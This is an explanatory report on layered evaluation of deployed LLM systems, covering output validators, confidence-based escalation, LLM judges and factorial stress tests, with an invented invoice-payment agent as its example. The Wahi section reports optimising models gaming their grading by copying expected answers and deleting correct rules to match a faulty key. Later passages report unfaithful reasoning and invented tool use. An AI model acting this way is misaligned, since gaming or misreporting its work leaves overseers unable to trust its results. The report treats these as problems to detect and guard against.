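# Layered Evaluation of Deployed LLM Systems: Output Checks, Confidence Thresholds, LLM Judges and Factorial Stress Tests

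## Why a deployed LLM system needs more than one kind of test

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue whatever text it receives. Businesses seldom use one on its own. They give it standing instructions, called prompts, connect it to their records and to tools such as a payment system, and add ordinary software to supply its work and deliver its results. A *deployed system* is the model and all these additions, in use on real cases. One example is Health in ChatGPT, which began rolling out to users in the United States in July 2026 and lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

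Layered evaluation tests a deployed LLM system in several ways at once. Rules in ordinary code check every output. Cases where the system's confidence falls below a threshold go to a person. A second language model grades a sample of the finished work, and planned experiments vary the circumstances of a case to test whether the answer changes when it should not. A deployed system needs all of these tests because it differs in several ways from a model tested in a laboratory.

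### Benchmarks and systems in use

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmark scores are reasonable for comparing two models, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular company's software pays the right supplier. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate LLM products, finds that the usual evaluation methods often examine a model in isolation from the interface, workflow and users around it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies the same reasoning to agents, which are systems that call tools over many steps. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together.

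A deployed system's performance can depend heavily on the parts around the model, such as the prompt. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) kept the model fixed (Llama 3 8B, a small open model) and replaced task-specific prompts with a generic set of good-practice rules. The pass rate fell from 100 to 90 percent on extracting data from text and from 93.3 to 80 percent on answering questions from supplied documents, while instruction-following improved. The two suites had only 20 and 15 cases, so each drop amounts to two cases and the size of the effect is very uncertain. A benchmark score for Llama 3 would have been the same before and after, because the model did not change.

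Scores also depend on the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95 percent.

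A system's inputs change after it is deployed. Suppliers redesign their invoices, customers phrase requests in ways no developer anticipated, and some people attack the system deliberately. Commey therefore separates offline evaluation, which runs a prepared set of cases before release to catch known failures, from online evaluation, which monitors live traffic for new ones. Detecting changes in inputs, known as drift, is among the unsolved problems listed in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers and was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

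A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Commey notes that this can happen even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of hardware arithmetic or the way a server handles simultaneous requests. Anthropic calculates how this variation affects reliability. If an agent succeeds on 75 percent of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that three in a row all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about the chance of at least one success. For a system that moves money, the relevant figure is the chance that every try succeeds, which a test that runs each case once cannot measure.

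Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live traffic often arrive late, are expensive to produce or never arrive. A company may not learn that it paid a bill twice until an auditor reconciles the accounts months later. In the meantime, it can only estimate its system's accuracy.

The model itself may also change. Commey points out that providers update their models frequently, sometimes without a new version number. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that organisations adjust their prompts and that the documents a system draws on change over time. A business that rents its model from a provider sees only some of these changes, so it governs its system "under partial observability", as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) puts it. The obvious remedy is to rerun a set of standard cases after every update, but *Test Before You Deploy* treats two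 questions as open: how to choose cases that cover the important behaviour, and where to set the pass mark when the same system can pass on one run and fail on the next.

### What an average hides

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads incoming invoices and drafts the payments. The agent and all its figures are invented. Each day it makes 10,000 payments that no person reviews beforehand, and 100 of them are wrong. That is 99 percent accuracy, which sounds respectable. The errors might fall like this:

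| Kind of invoice | Payments without review | Wrong | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, known supplier and account | 9,800 | 30 | 99.7% | A delivery charge is slightly off |
| Close match to an invoice already paid | 120 | 48 | 60% | The company pays a whole bill twice |
| Supplier's bank details recently changed | 80 | 22 | 72.5% | The money goes to a stranger |
| **All** | **10,000** | **100** | **99%** | |

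The two unusual kinds of invoice make up 2 percent of the payments but account for 70 percent of the errors, and those errors are the expensive ones. If the agent started paying every near-duplicate wrongly, overall accuracy would fall only from 99 to about 98.3 percent. A manager watching a dashboard could easily mistake that drop for noise.

Testing more ordinary cases does not help much. Commey suggests prepared sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A random draw of 200 from these payments would contain about four invoices of the two risky kinds, with one or two errors among them. This is why the advice is to fill such sets with cases chosen for the failures they might provoke, although that works only for failures somebody has already thought of.

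### One payment through the layers

Each day the agent drafts 500 wrong payments along with the correct ones. Two layers remove 400 of the wrong ones before any money moves, which leaves the 100 wrong payments.

When an invoice for office paper arrives by email, the agent reads the supplier, amount and account number, looks up the purchase order and drafts a payment. Ordinary code then runs *deterministic checks*, or validators, which always give the same verdict on the same output. One check tests whether the account number matches the one on file, and another tests whether the company has already paid an invoice with the same invoice number. A draft that fails any check goes no further. These checks stop 250 of the 500 wrong drafts, but they miss a duplicate invoice with an altered invoice number.

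The *confidence gate* comes next. Each draft has a confidence score, which is meant to estimate how likely the draft is to be correct. The system pays if the score is above a set threshold and hands the case to a person, which is called *escalation*, if the score is below it. The gate escalates 150 of the remaining 250 wrong drafts, along with some correct ones that staff review unnecessarily. If the staff catch every error in the escalated cases, 100 wrong payments still go out.

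An *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade outputs against written criteria, later grades a sample of the 10,000 unreviewed payments. By then the money has been sent, and grading cannot recover it. But the company can use the grades to estimate how often the agent fails, and it can use the failures it finds to write new rules for the deterministic checks. The judge comes last and grades only a sample largely because of cost. According to Anthropic's comparison, graders written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model graders can handle nuance, but they cost more and need calibration against human experts, who remain the standard but are slow and expensive.

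*Factorial stress tests* run alongside this flow, on copies, without making real payments. Testers give the agent the same invoice under every combination of several circumstances, such as with and without a note that a director has already approved it, and with and without a same-day deadline. If adding the note alone turns a refusal into a payment, the agent has a weakness that ordinary traffic might not expose for months, because real invoices do not come in pairs that differ only by such a note.

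All of these results help the company set the agent's *autonomy level*, which is how much it may do before a person checks its work. A cautious company starts in *shadow mode*, in which the agent processes real invoices while people make the actual payments. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses because it lets an organisation measure accuracy and safety on real work without risk to patients. If the judge's sample contains more errors after a model update, the company can reduce the agent's autonomy by raising the confidence threshold or returning it to shadow mode.

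### How to measure a check

*Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that a check or judge flags. The deterministic checks flag 250 of 500 wrong drafts, so their sensitivity is 50 percent. The gate escalates 150 of the 250 that reach it, which is 60 percent. Together they catch 400 of 500, or 80 percent. Multiplying the miss rates gives the same result, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 100 of the 500 drafts. This works only because the 60 percent describes errors that the checks had already missed. A company that measured its gate on a different batch of errors could not simply multiply the rates, because the two layers may miss the same cases.

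*Specificity* is the share of good outputs that a check lets pass, and a *false alarm* is a good output that it flags. A check that stopped every payment would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it would be useless. When errors are rare, even a check with high specificity can raise many false alarms for each real error. Of the 10,000 unreviewed payments, 9,900 are correct, so a further check with 99 percent specificity would raise 99 false alarms, about as many as there are real errors.

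A single agreement figure hides this trade-off. A judge that approved everything would be right on about 99 percent of those payments but have a sensitivity of zero. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of a different field (how websites get into AI-written answers), therefore recommends that researchers who use LLM judges validate them on a sample graded by people and report sensitivity and specificity alongside overall agreement.

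The invented agent's true number of errors is given, but a real company has to estimate its own from a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 200 of the day's 10,000 unreviewed payments at random and finds 2 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent, but by chance another sample of 200 might include no errors, or five. A *95 percent confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 such samples. For 2 errors in 200, a standard method gives roughly 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or about 12 to 360 wrong payments a day. That range is too wide to settle whether the agent should have more freedom.

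### Where the combination comes from

Jones (2026) proposed combining four existing methods as layers in *ChatGPT Health Identified Respiratory Failure. Then It Said Wait*, an episode of Nate B. Jones's AI commentary programme from 18 March 2026. The episode responded to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a study in which OpenAI's health tool understated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies. According to a published summary of the episode, the layers are progressive autonomy, with people handling the unusual cases; deterministic rules that compare a model's written reasoning with its final output; a continuous review loop that is designed to produce false alarms rather than misses and re-examines passed runs as well as flagged ones; and factorial stress tests for high-stakes agents. Jones also gave an invoice example in which an average accuracy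 of 87 percent can hide failures on altered duplicates.

Accounts of the proposal differ. The episode summary does not mention an LLM judge, though reviewing thousands of runs a day would be hard to staff without one. Confidence thresholds appear in the companion article, *A Single Sentence from a Family Member Shifted an AI Diagnosis 12x* (Alex, 2026), which summarises the architecture as confidence routing, deterministic validation and stress testing. Alex's other summary of the same article adds the injection of adversarial inputs. All versions are a commentator's advice. The health study used a factorial stress test but did not try out the other layers, so it is much stronger evidence for the problem than for the four-part remedy.

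Others divide the subject differently. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by what might go wrong, in six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A confidence gate and an LLM judge would both fall mostly under functionality, and Jones's scheme doesn't cover much of the rest, such as whether the servers stay up. Commey sorts by application, with a core set of tests for every LLM product and extra tests for those that retrieve documents or use tools. Anthropic lists six methods, including user feedback and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. It justifies combining them with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer of defence has holes and the next layer covers some of them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, organises its documentation around software releases. A new version runs in shadow beside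 the old one, continuous grading of sampled traffic can trigger an automatic return to the previous version, and the business's own managers and subject experts must approve any change that increases an agent's autonomy.

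## Deterministic checks on every output

The invoice agent's deterministic checks stop 250 of the 500 wrong payments it drafts each day. How much a check can catch depends on what it compares the output with. The simplest checks compare the output with a template, and the most demanding compare it with a bank's records or a written policy.

### Format and schema

Software cannot easily use prose, so many deployed systems have the model return its result as JSON, a text format that labels every value. A *schema* lists the labels that must appear and the type of value each may hold, such as text for a supplier's name and a number for an amount. If a draft passes a schema check, the payment software can read it, but the amount may still be wrong.

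Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often that happens by having 21 models extract facts from supplied material into a given schema. Nearly all the output fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0 percent of the values right on text passages, 67.2 percent on scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meetings. Every model worked from a written transcript, so poor vision or hearing does not explain the drop. GPT-5.4, which led the overall ranking, fitted the schema 99.3 percent of the time but got a whole record exactly right only 46.9 percent of the time. Some of these errors would be harmless, because the scoring was strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the key had "American".

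### Constrained decoding

A schema check rejects malformed output after the model has written it, while *constrained decoding* prevents the model from writing it. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the schema and scales up the other probabilities.

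Suppose the next item is a currency, and the model gives 50 percent to "USD", 20 percent to "EUR" and 30 percent to "dollars". If the schema allows only three-letter codes, "dollars" drops out and "USD" rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general case. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step towards the correct answer. After masking, the chance of that answer is

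P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never larger than 1, so the chance of a correct answer cannot fall. The proof assumes that the prompt, the required format and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the correct answer fits the constraint. In the group's tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding did as well as or better than unconstrained decoding under those conditions. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 percent, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers.

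If the constraint excludes the correct answer, the model cannot produce it. For example, if a schema lists only dollars and euros, an invoice in Swiss francs becomes a valid draft in the wrong currency. A schema with no option to escalate has the same flaw, and adding that option may not fully fix it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted small models to a one-line choice of ten tool names or "None". The models got better at picking the right tool, but in four of six tests they got worse at declining when no tool fitted, by up to 29.5 points. They had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

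Constrained decoding also does little for a model that already writes valid output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a schema changed function-calling accuracy by 0.0 points for such models from the Llama and Mistral families.

### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt fixed, but a developer who wants JSON has to ask for it, and the request itself can lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free writing with four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. In six open-weight models, the instruction to use a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by about 1.6 more. The instruction alone caused no loss on average in three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, but one of them, GPT-5.4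 nano, became much less accurate when constrained decoding enforced formats other than JSON.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a far larger loss in the same Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent on hard competition mathematics. The loss was probably larger because Fan's schema demanded more. It had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and Haiku often ran out of room before it finished. GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 28 points even when it had enough room to finish, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. On a harder contest, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent, or 7 problems in 133. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's capacity, so it does harm mainly on problems near the model's limit.

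Enforcing a schema reduces accuracy most in very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent, but correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. In a separate calendar task, one model answered a request for a 30-minute meeting with a valid entry lasting 180 minutes. Enforcement cut correct bookings in that task from 91.5 to 48.0 percent, although every entry was valid with or without it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof suggests that something besides the masking contributed to the drop, such as a difference in the prompt or the layout.

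The usual remedy is to let the model reason in prose before formatting the answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, and Fan recovered 80 percent of it in Haiku and 87 percent in GPT-4o mini. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Copying figures from an invoice is easier than competition mathematics, so the invoice agent would probably lose less accuracy. Its owners can measure the loss by running the same invoices with and without the schema.

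### Values, records and an altered duplicate

Besides format, a check can test whether values are allowed and agree with one another, and can also compare them with a database. The invoice agent's checks include four such rules. Suppose a supplier sends invoice 20417 for office paper and the company pays it. Two weeks later, the same bill arrives again, numbered 20417-B.

| Rule | The second invoice | Result |
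|---|---|---|
| 1. The currency is on the approved list and the amount is above zero. | US dollars, $1,240 | Pass |
| 2. The items and the delivery charge add up to the total. | 40 boxes at $30, plus $40 delivery, make $1,240 | Pass |
| 3. The account number matches the one on file for the supplier. | Same account as before | Pass |
| 4. The company has not already paid an invoice with this number. | It paid 20417, not 20417-B | Pass |

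Every rule works as written, but the company still pays twice. Rules 1 and 2 use only the draft and guarantee that it is internally consistent, so a consistent duplicate passes them. Rule 4 is meant to catch duplicates, but it compares only the number, which is the one thing that changed.

A fifth rule could hold for staff review any invoice that closely matches a paid one in supplier, goods and amount. Each day, 120 of the agent's unreviewed payments match this rule. Of these, 48 are wrong and 72 are correct, such as payments for regular monthly orders. If staff judged all 120 correctly, wrong payments would fall from 100 a day to 52. That is probably worth 120 reviews, since each duplicate costs the company the full amount of an invoice.

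Rule 3 has a different weakness. It ensures that the draft matches the company's file, but the file may be wrong. If a fraudster has already persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's bank details, the fraudster's account passes the check.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts checks into levels by their source of truth. The lowest level is a model's own assurance that it has checked its work. Rules derived from the text in hand, such as Rule 2, come next, followed by comparisons with independent facts. Checks at these levels can confirm that an answer is correct, but they cannot show that nothing is missing. In Yin's example, a model proposed only 2 for a mathematics problem whose answers are 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed it, and nothing prompted the checker to try 0. Similarly, no rule that examines payment drafts can find an invoice for which the agent never drafted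 a payment. To find it, the company has to compare the list of invoices received with the drafts.

### The state of the world after an action

A payment can go wrong even when the draft is correct. Yin distinguishes three kinds of evidence: that somebody authorised an action, that a statement is true, and that the action took place. A *state check* supplies the third kind. After the agent reports a payment, ordinary code queries the bank and confirms that $1,240 left the company once and reached the intended account.

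Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, describe a failure that such a check would catch. The developers of their company's food and drink ordering agent made its rule against placing unconfirmed orders too strict. For a time, in about half of the exchanges, the customer confirmed an order and the agent did not place it. Overall scores from an LLM judge barely changed, and people found the fault only by reviewing the conversations exhaustively. Querying the order database after each confirmation would have exposed it immediately.

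Checking the record of tool calls can also reveal actions that an agent only claims to have taken. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites work by Gurram in which deterministic checks of these records exposed invented tool use and valid calls with wrong arguments, and changed the LLM judges' ranking of models.

A state check does not show whether the action was a good idea. The second payment for the office paper would pass because the bank recorded it correctly. The check also runs after the action, which matters more for money sent abroad than for a restaurant order.

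### Policy rules, and checks that only resemble them

Some policies are precise enough to write as code, such as "a payment above $10,000 needs two approvals". Such a rule can be both correct and complete for the cases it covers, because the program can work out every possible outcome. Yin demonstrates this with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to assess suspected appendicitis from eight findings. When a finding is missing, the program calculates the range of scores the patient could have. One fictional patient could have scored anywhere from 3 to 8, so the rule did not support a firm diagnosis. Another lacked a blood count but would score 7 to 9, which is high risk, whatever the result.

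The guarantee covers only the rule. The policy may still be unwise or the inputs inaccurate. If a language model reads the approvals from an email thread and miscounts them, the rule returns the wrong verdict every time. Yin also argues that no checker can be complete for every kind of claim. Some properties of programs are mathematically undecidable, and whether a diagnosis is right depends on facts outside any formal system.

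Other checks look like fixed rules in a settings file, but a language model decides whether the text passes. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source package for adding checks to a model. Its checks on incoming requests, outgoing answers and facts all worked this way, using a model from the same family as the one being guarded. In 30 runs per condition, the input check blocked every attack and the output check blocked none. The fact check, which used a prompt Yin wrote, caught every contradiction. No check raised a false alarm. Yin tested only a few attacks on one tier of model, so the results are weak evidence of the package's general reliability.

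Yin found that one option appeared to switch on the fact check but had no effect unless the operator also enabled the check elsewhere. With only the first option set, contradictory facts passed in all 30 runs. Other systems can have the same problem, and a company can guard against it by regularly sending each check an input that it should reject.

### When a check fails

When an output fails a check, the system can *retry* by sending the error back to the model for another attempt. It can *repair* the output in code, for instance by rewriting "3 March" as a standard date. It can also *hold* the action or escalate it to a person. The invoice agent holds every draft that fails.

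Retries work well for broken formatting, but as Ray points out, they do nothing for an answer that is valid but wrong, because such an answer never triggers a retry. They can also create valid but wrong answers. Suppose the agent misreads the paper bill's total as $1,420. Rule 2 rejects the draft because the items and delivery come to $1,240. The model might then reread the invoice and correct the total, or it might raise the delivery charge by $180, and either draft would pass. If retries made one in ten of the 250 rejected drafts pass while still wrong, 25 more errors a day would reach the confidence gate. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, the gate would catch 15 of them, and the other 10 would go out as payments.

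Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that allowed a model three attempts and kept the earlier objections in view. Wahi acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit the grader better. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A company could also compare the new draft with the old one and escalate it if a value unrelated to the objections has changed.

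Repairs become dangerous when code fills in a missing value. Wahi's early software used one model to improve another's instructions for rating program code out of 5. The first model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the second stopped producing ratings, and the software silently entered a 3 wherever a rating was missing. The 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. Code should leave missing values missing, as Yin's program for checking printable images does by recording a separate "skip" result that does not count as a pass.

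### Comparing the explanation with the answer

Jones also proposes a more ambitious rule that compares a system's stated reasoning with its recommendation. The idea comes from a pattern in the health study. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case and still advised waiting. A rule for such a tool might hold any answer whose explanation names a danger sign but whose recommendation is not urgent.

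To apply the rule, code has to find danger signs in prose, and a simple word search handles negation poorly. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes asthma explanations with phrases such as "not in obvious respiratory failure". A search for "respiratory failure" would correctly hold that answer, but it would also hold an answer that gave the same reassurance to someone with a mild cough. If the programmer excludes negated phrases, the rule misses the asthma case, because the explanation then supports the advice to wait. The rule would work better on the study's case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, because most of the published explanations name the condition outright.

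A second language model could handle negation, but the check would no longer be deterministic, and models can miss gaps in medical reasoning. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 did not recognise that its own explanation of a diagnosis was incomplete.

Even a perfect comparison would help only if the explanation reflected what produced the answer. Researchers call this property *faithfulness* and mostly study it in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one test, researchers plant a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models frequently follow such a hint without mentioning it. In another test, set out in *Position* (2026), researchers change the facts that the reasoning presented as decisive. If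 the answer does not change as the reasoning implies it should, those facts were not decisive.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that a model may keep writing reasons long after it has settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out to solve the problem. That may apply more to a long calculation than to a short explanation for a patient.

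*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) comes closest to testing the rule. It examines how three models reason when they should stay faithful to a source text but may override it. In 65.1 percent of cases, the Claude model first argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3 percent of cases. The models almost never reasoned clearly in favour of the faithful answer and then gave an unfaithful one, which is the only one of these patterns that comparing the reasoning with the answer could catch. The task was not medical and the models are no longer current, but the result suggests that the rule would miss most failures of this kind.

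Reasoning and answer can also agree because both start from the same mistake. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study that put invented details, such as a false laboratory value, in medical prompts. The models built their reasoning around the false detail in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards.

A company that buys a model may find little published evidence on how faithful its reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods. Outside researchers have evaluated 18 leading models, showing that a common test is possible.

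The rule still takes little enough compute to keep for the occasional explicit contradiction. A rule that checks the inputs and ignores the explanation is likely to catch more. Yin tested one on 20 fictional medical cases. It held any confident diagnosis that lacked supporting laboratory results. It caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked correct, and raised no false alarms. Yin wrote the cases and adjusted the rule on them, so this is only a demonstration. The equivalent for the invoice agent is to check each invoice for duplicates among those already paid, regardless of the agent's explanation.

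### When a rule and a judge disagree

Companies use LLM judges to assess the many qualities that cannot be reduced to a rule, such as whether a contract review has found the most serious problem. Wahi argues from experience that when a rule and a judge disagree, the rule should prevail. Over several months, Wahi ran automated loops that improved the prompts of systems for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One model proposed a change to a prompt, and a second, the "Teacher", graded the proposal. Software then reran the test cases.

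Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries. Some were errors of judgement. One judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that would exhaust a computer's memory; a human expert gave it 1. Another judge failed a system for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon. Other failures came from the scoring software, like the silent 3s, or from the answer key. A data-import error marked some faulty contracts as compliant, and the optimising model then deleted correct tax rules from its prompt to match the key. In the rest, models exploited the scoring, for instance by finding and copying the expected answers.

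Wahi's response was five layers of deterministic protection:

1. The system under test runs in a sealed environment with no access to stored answers.
2. The models that diagnose faults, propose changes and grade them have no tools and see only what the controlling program sends them.
3. Code limits the size of each change, scans it for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still loads and asks for the same output format.
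4. Some test cases stay hidden from all the models that take part in the improvement.
5. The test set includes "canary" cases that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

The system keeps a change only if it passes both the coded checks and the Teacher, and the measured pass rate does not fall. The Teacher cannot override a rejection by the coded checks. Similarly, in the invoice agent, a judge placed before payment could stop a draft that had passed all four rules, but it could not release one that had failed any of them.

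In about fifty rounds, the protections rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the coded checks and been approved by the Teacher, but rerunning the tests showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The count is slightly overstated because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says elsewhere only a person noticed.

Wahi found no deterministic fix for a judge that ranks a trivial fault above a serious one, or that rejects correct reasoning because the wording differs from the key. Code catches only the patterns on its list, and it can conflict with the models' instructions. The instructions allowed four edits per change, but the code rejected more than two. Rules can also fail correct answers. One of Wahi's required a quotation to overlap by half with the expected passage, so it failed correct answers that left out boilerplate.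 If no model may override such a rule, a person must be able to. All the evidence comes from one developer's systems and one family of models, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

### Testing the checks themselves

The code around a model needs its own tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), the first study of how thoroughly developers test this code, cites evidence that bugs are common where it handles a model's output. Zhang and colleagues built a way to test such code without calling a model. They divided their ordering agent's code into parts, such as recognising menu items, deciding when to escalate and recalculating prices. They gave each part its own group of test cases with fixed inputs and expected results. The main set of 225 cases runs in 2.4 seconds, while a single live conversation with the agent typically takes 73 seconds. This speed lets the developers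 run the set after every change and block any change that lowers a group's score.

To evaluate the method, the team broke seven parts, one at a time. Disabling escalation lowered the overall pass rate by only 4.6 points, but it lowered the score on the group of cases that test escalation by 50. Six of the seven faults lowered the overall rate by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the affected group's score by 25 to 91. The seventh, in recognising menu items, lowered the overall rate by 26 points because many other parts depend on it. Each affected group's drop is unsurprising, since the developers wrote its cases to test that part. The more useful findings are that the overall rate hid most of the faults and that the other groups mostly stayed level, which made the broken part easy to find.

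The developers chose the seven faults themselves. When they restored two real bugs from the agent's history, no group's score changed, because no test covered either behaviour. The expected results also record how the agent behaved when the developers set the baseline, so a rule that was already wrong then keeps passing. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call the suite a drift detector. The suite does report a group with no cases as uncovered instead of giving it 100 percent. Four groups were empty, including the one that should have tested whether a confirmed order was placed.

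## Confidence scores and the threshold for asking a person

Drafts that pass the deterministic checks go on to the confidence gate, which needs a threshold that reflects the company's costs and a score that reflects the chance of an error. Calculating the threshold takes one line of algebra, but finding a good score is much harder.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a draft is correct, c_l the labour cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong action. A review costs c_l whether or not the draft is correct. Paying without review costs nothing if the draft is correct and c_w if it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × c_w. Paying is therefore cheaper when

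(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, or equivalently p > 1 − c_l / c_w

Suppose a review costs the company $3, and an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong delivery charge, costs $60 to trace and correct. The threshold is then 1 − 3/60, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.95, paying without a review costs an average of 0.05 × $60, or $3, the same as a review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, assuming that the costs are known, that an escalated case costs only the reviewer's labour, and that the scores match the true probabilities.

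More expensive mistakes need a higher threshold. If the company could never recover its duplicate $1,240 payment for office paper, a $3 review would be worthwhile whenever the probability that the payment was correct was below 1 − 3/1,240, or about 0.998. A gate can use different thresholds for large and small payments.

Suppose every score is 5 points too high, so a draft with a true probability of 0.90 scores 0.95. The gate then pays drafts with true probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, which should have gone to a clerk. Of 100 drafts with a true probability of 0.92, about 8 would be wrong, costing about $480, while reviewing all 100 would cost $300. If scores were instead 5 points too low, a draft would need a true probability of 1.00 to score 0.95, so clerks would review almost every draft. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

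The threshold of 0.95 applies to each draft separately, not to the average accuracy of all payments. For example, eighty drafts with a 0.975 probability of being correct and ten with a 0.75 probability average 0.95. A company that aimed only for that average would pay all ninety, even though paying one of the ten without review costs $15 on average and reviewing it costs $3.

### Leaving the decision to the model

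Some systems have no separate gate, and the model itself chooses whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. Each model predicted a decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying that accuracy, the researchers estimated what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

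The thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5 mini to more than 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent is extrapolated from a fitted line and means that the model would probably escalate more than half its cases even if the hint stated perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold, and GPT-5 nano's was 91 percent. The prompts included no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could see its escalations rise or fall sharply without changing its policy.

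The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 conditions, or 66 percent. GPT-5 mini's estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low for loans and 27 points too high for comments.

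In a further test, the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the best threshold 0.75. With this information, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 62.0 percent without it. When the model could also reason at length first, it reached 78.8 percent. The same combination raised GPT-5 mini from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

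Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. Afterward, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 98 to 100 percent of the time, even on the film task, which was not in the training examples. However, those examples taught the model to copy the accuracy from the hint and weigh it against the costs. Without a hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. It had learned to apply a threshold, which a line of ordinary code can do, but it still could not estimate how likely it was to be right.

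### Where a score can come from

A gate written in code applies the threshold reliably, but it has to get its score from somewhere. There are five common sources:

| Source | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives a number, usually from 0 to 100, for its own answer | Only a prompt |
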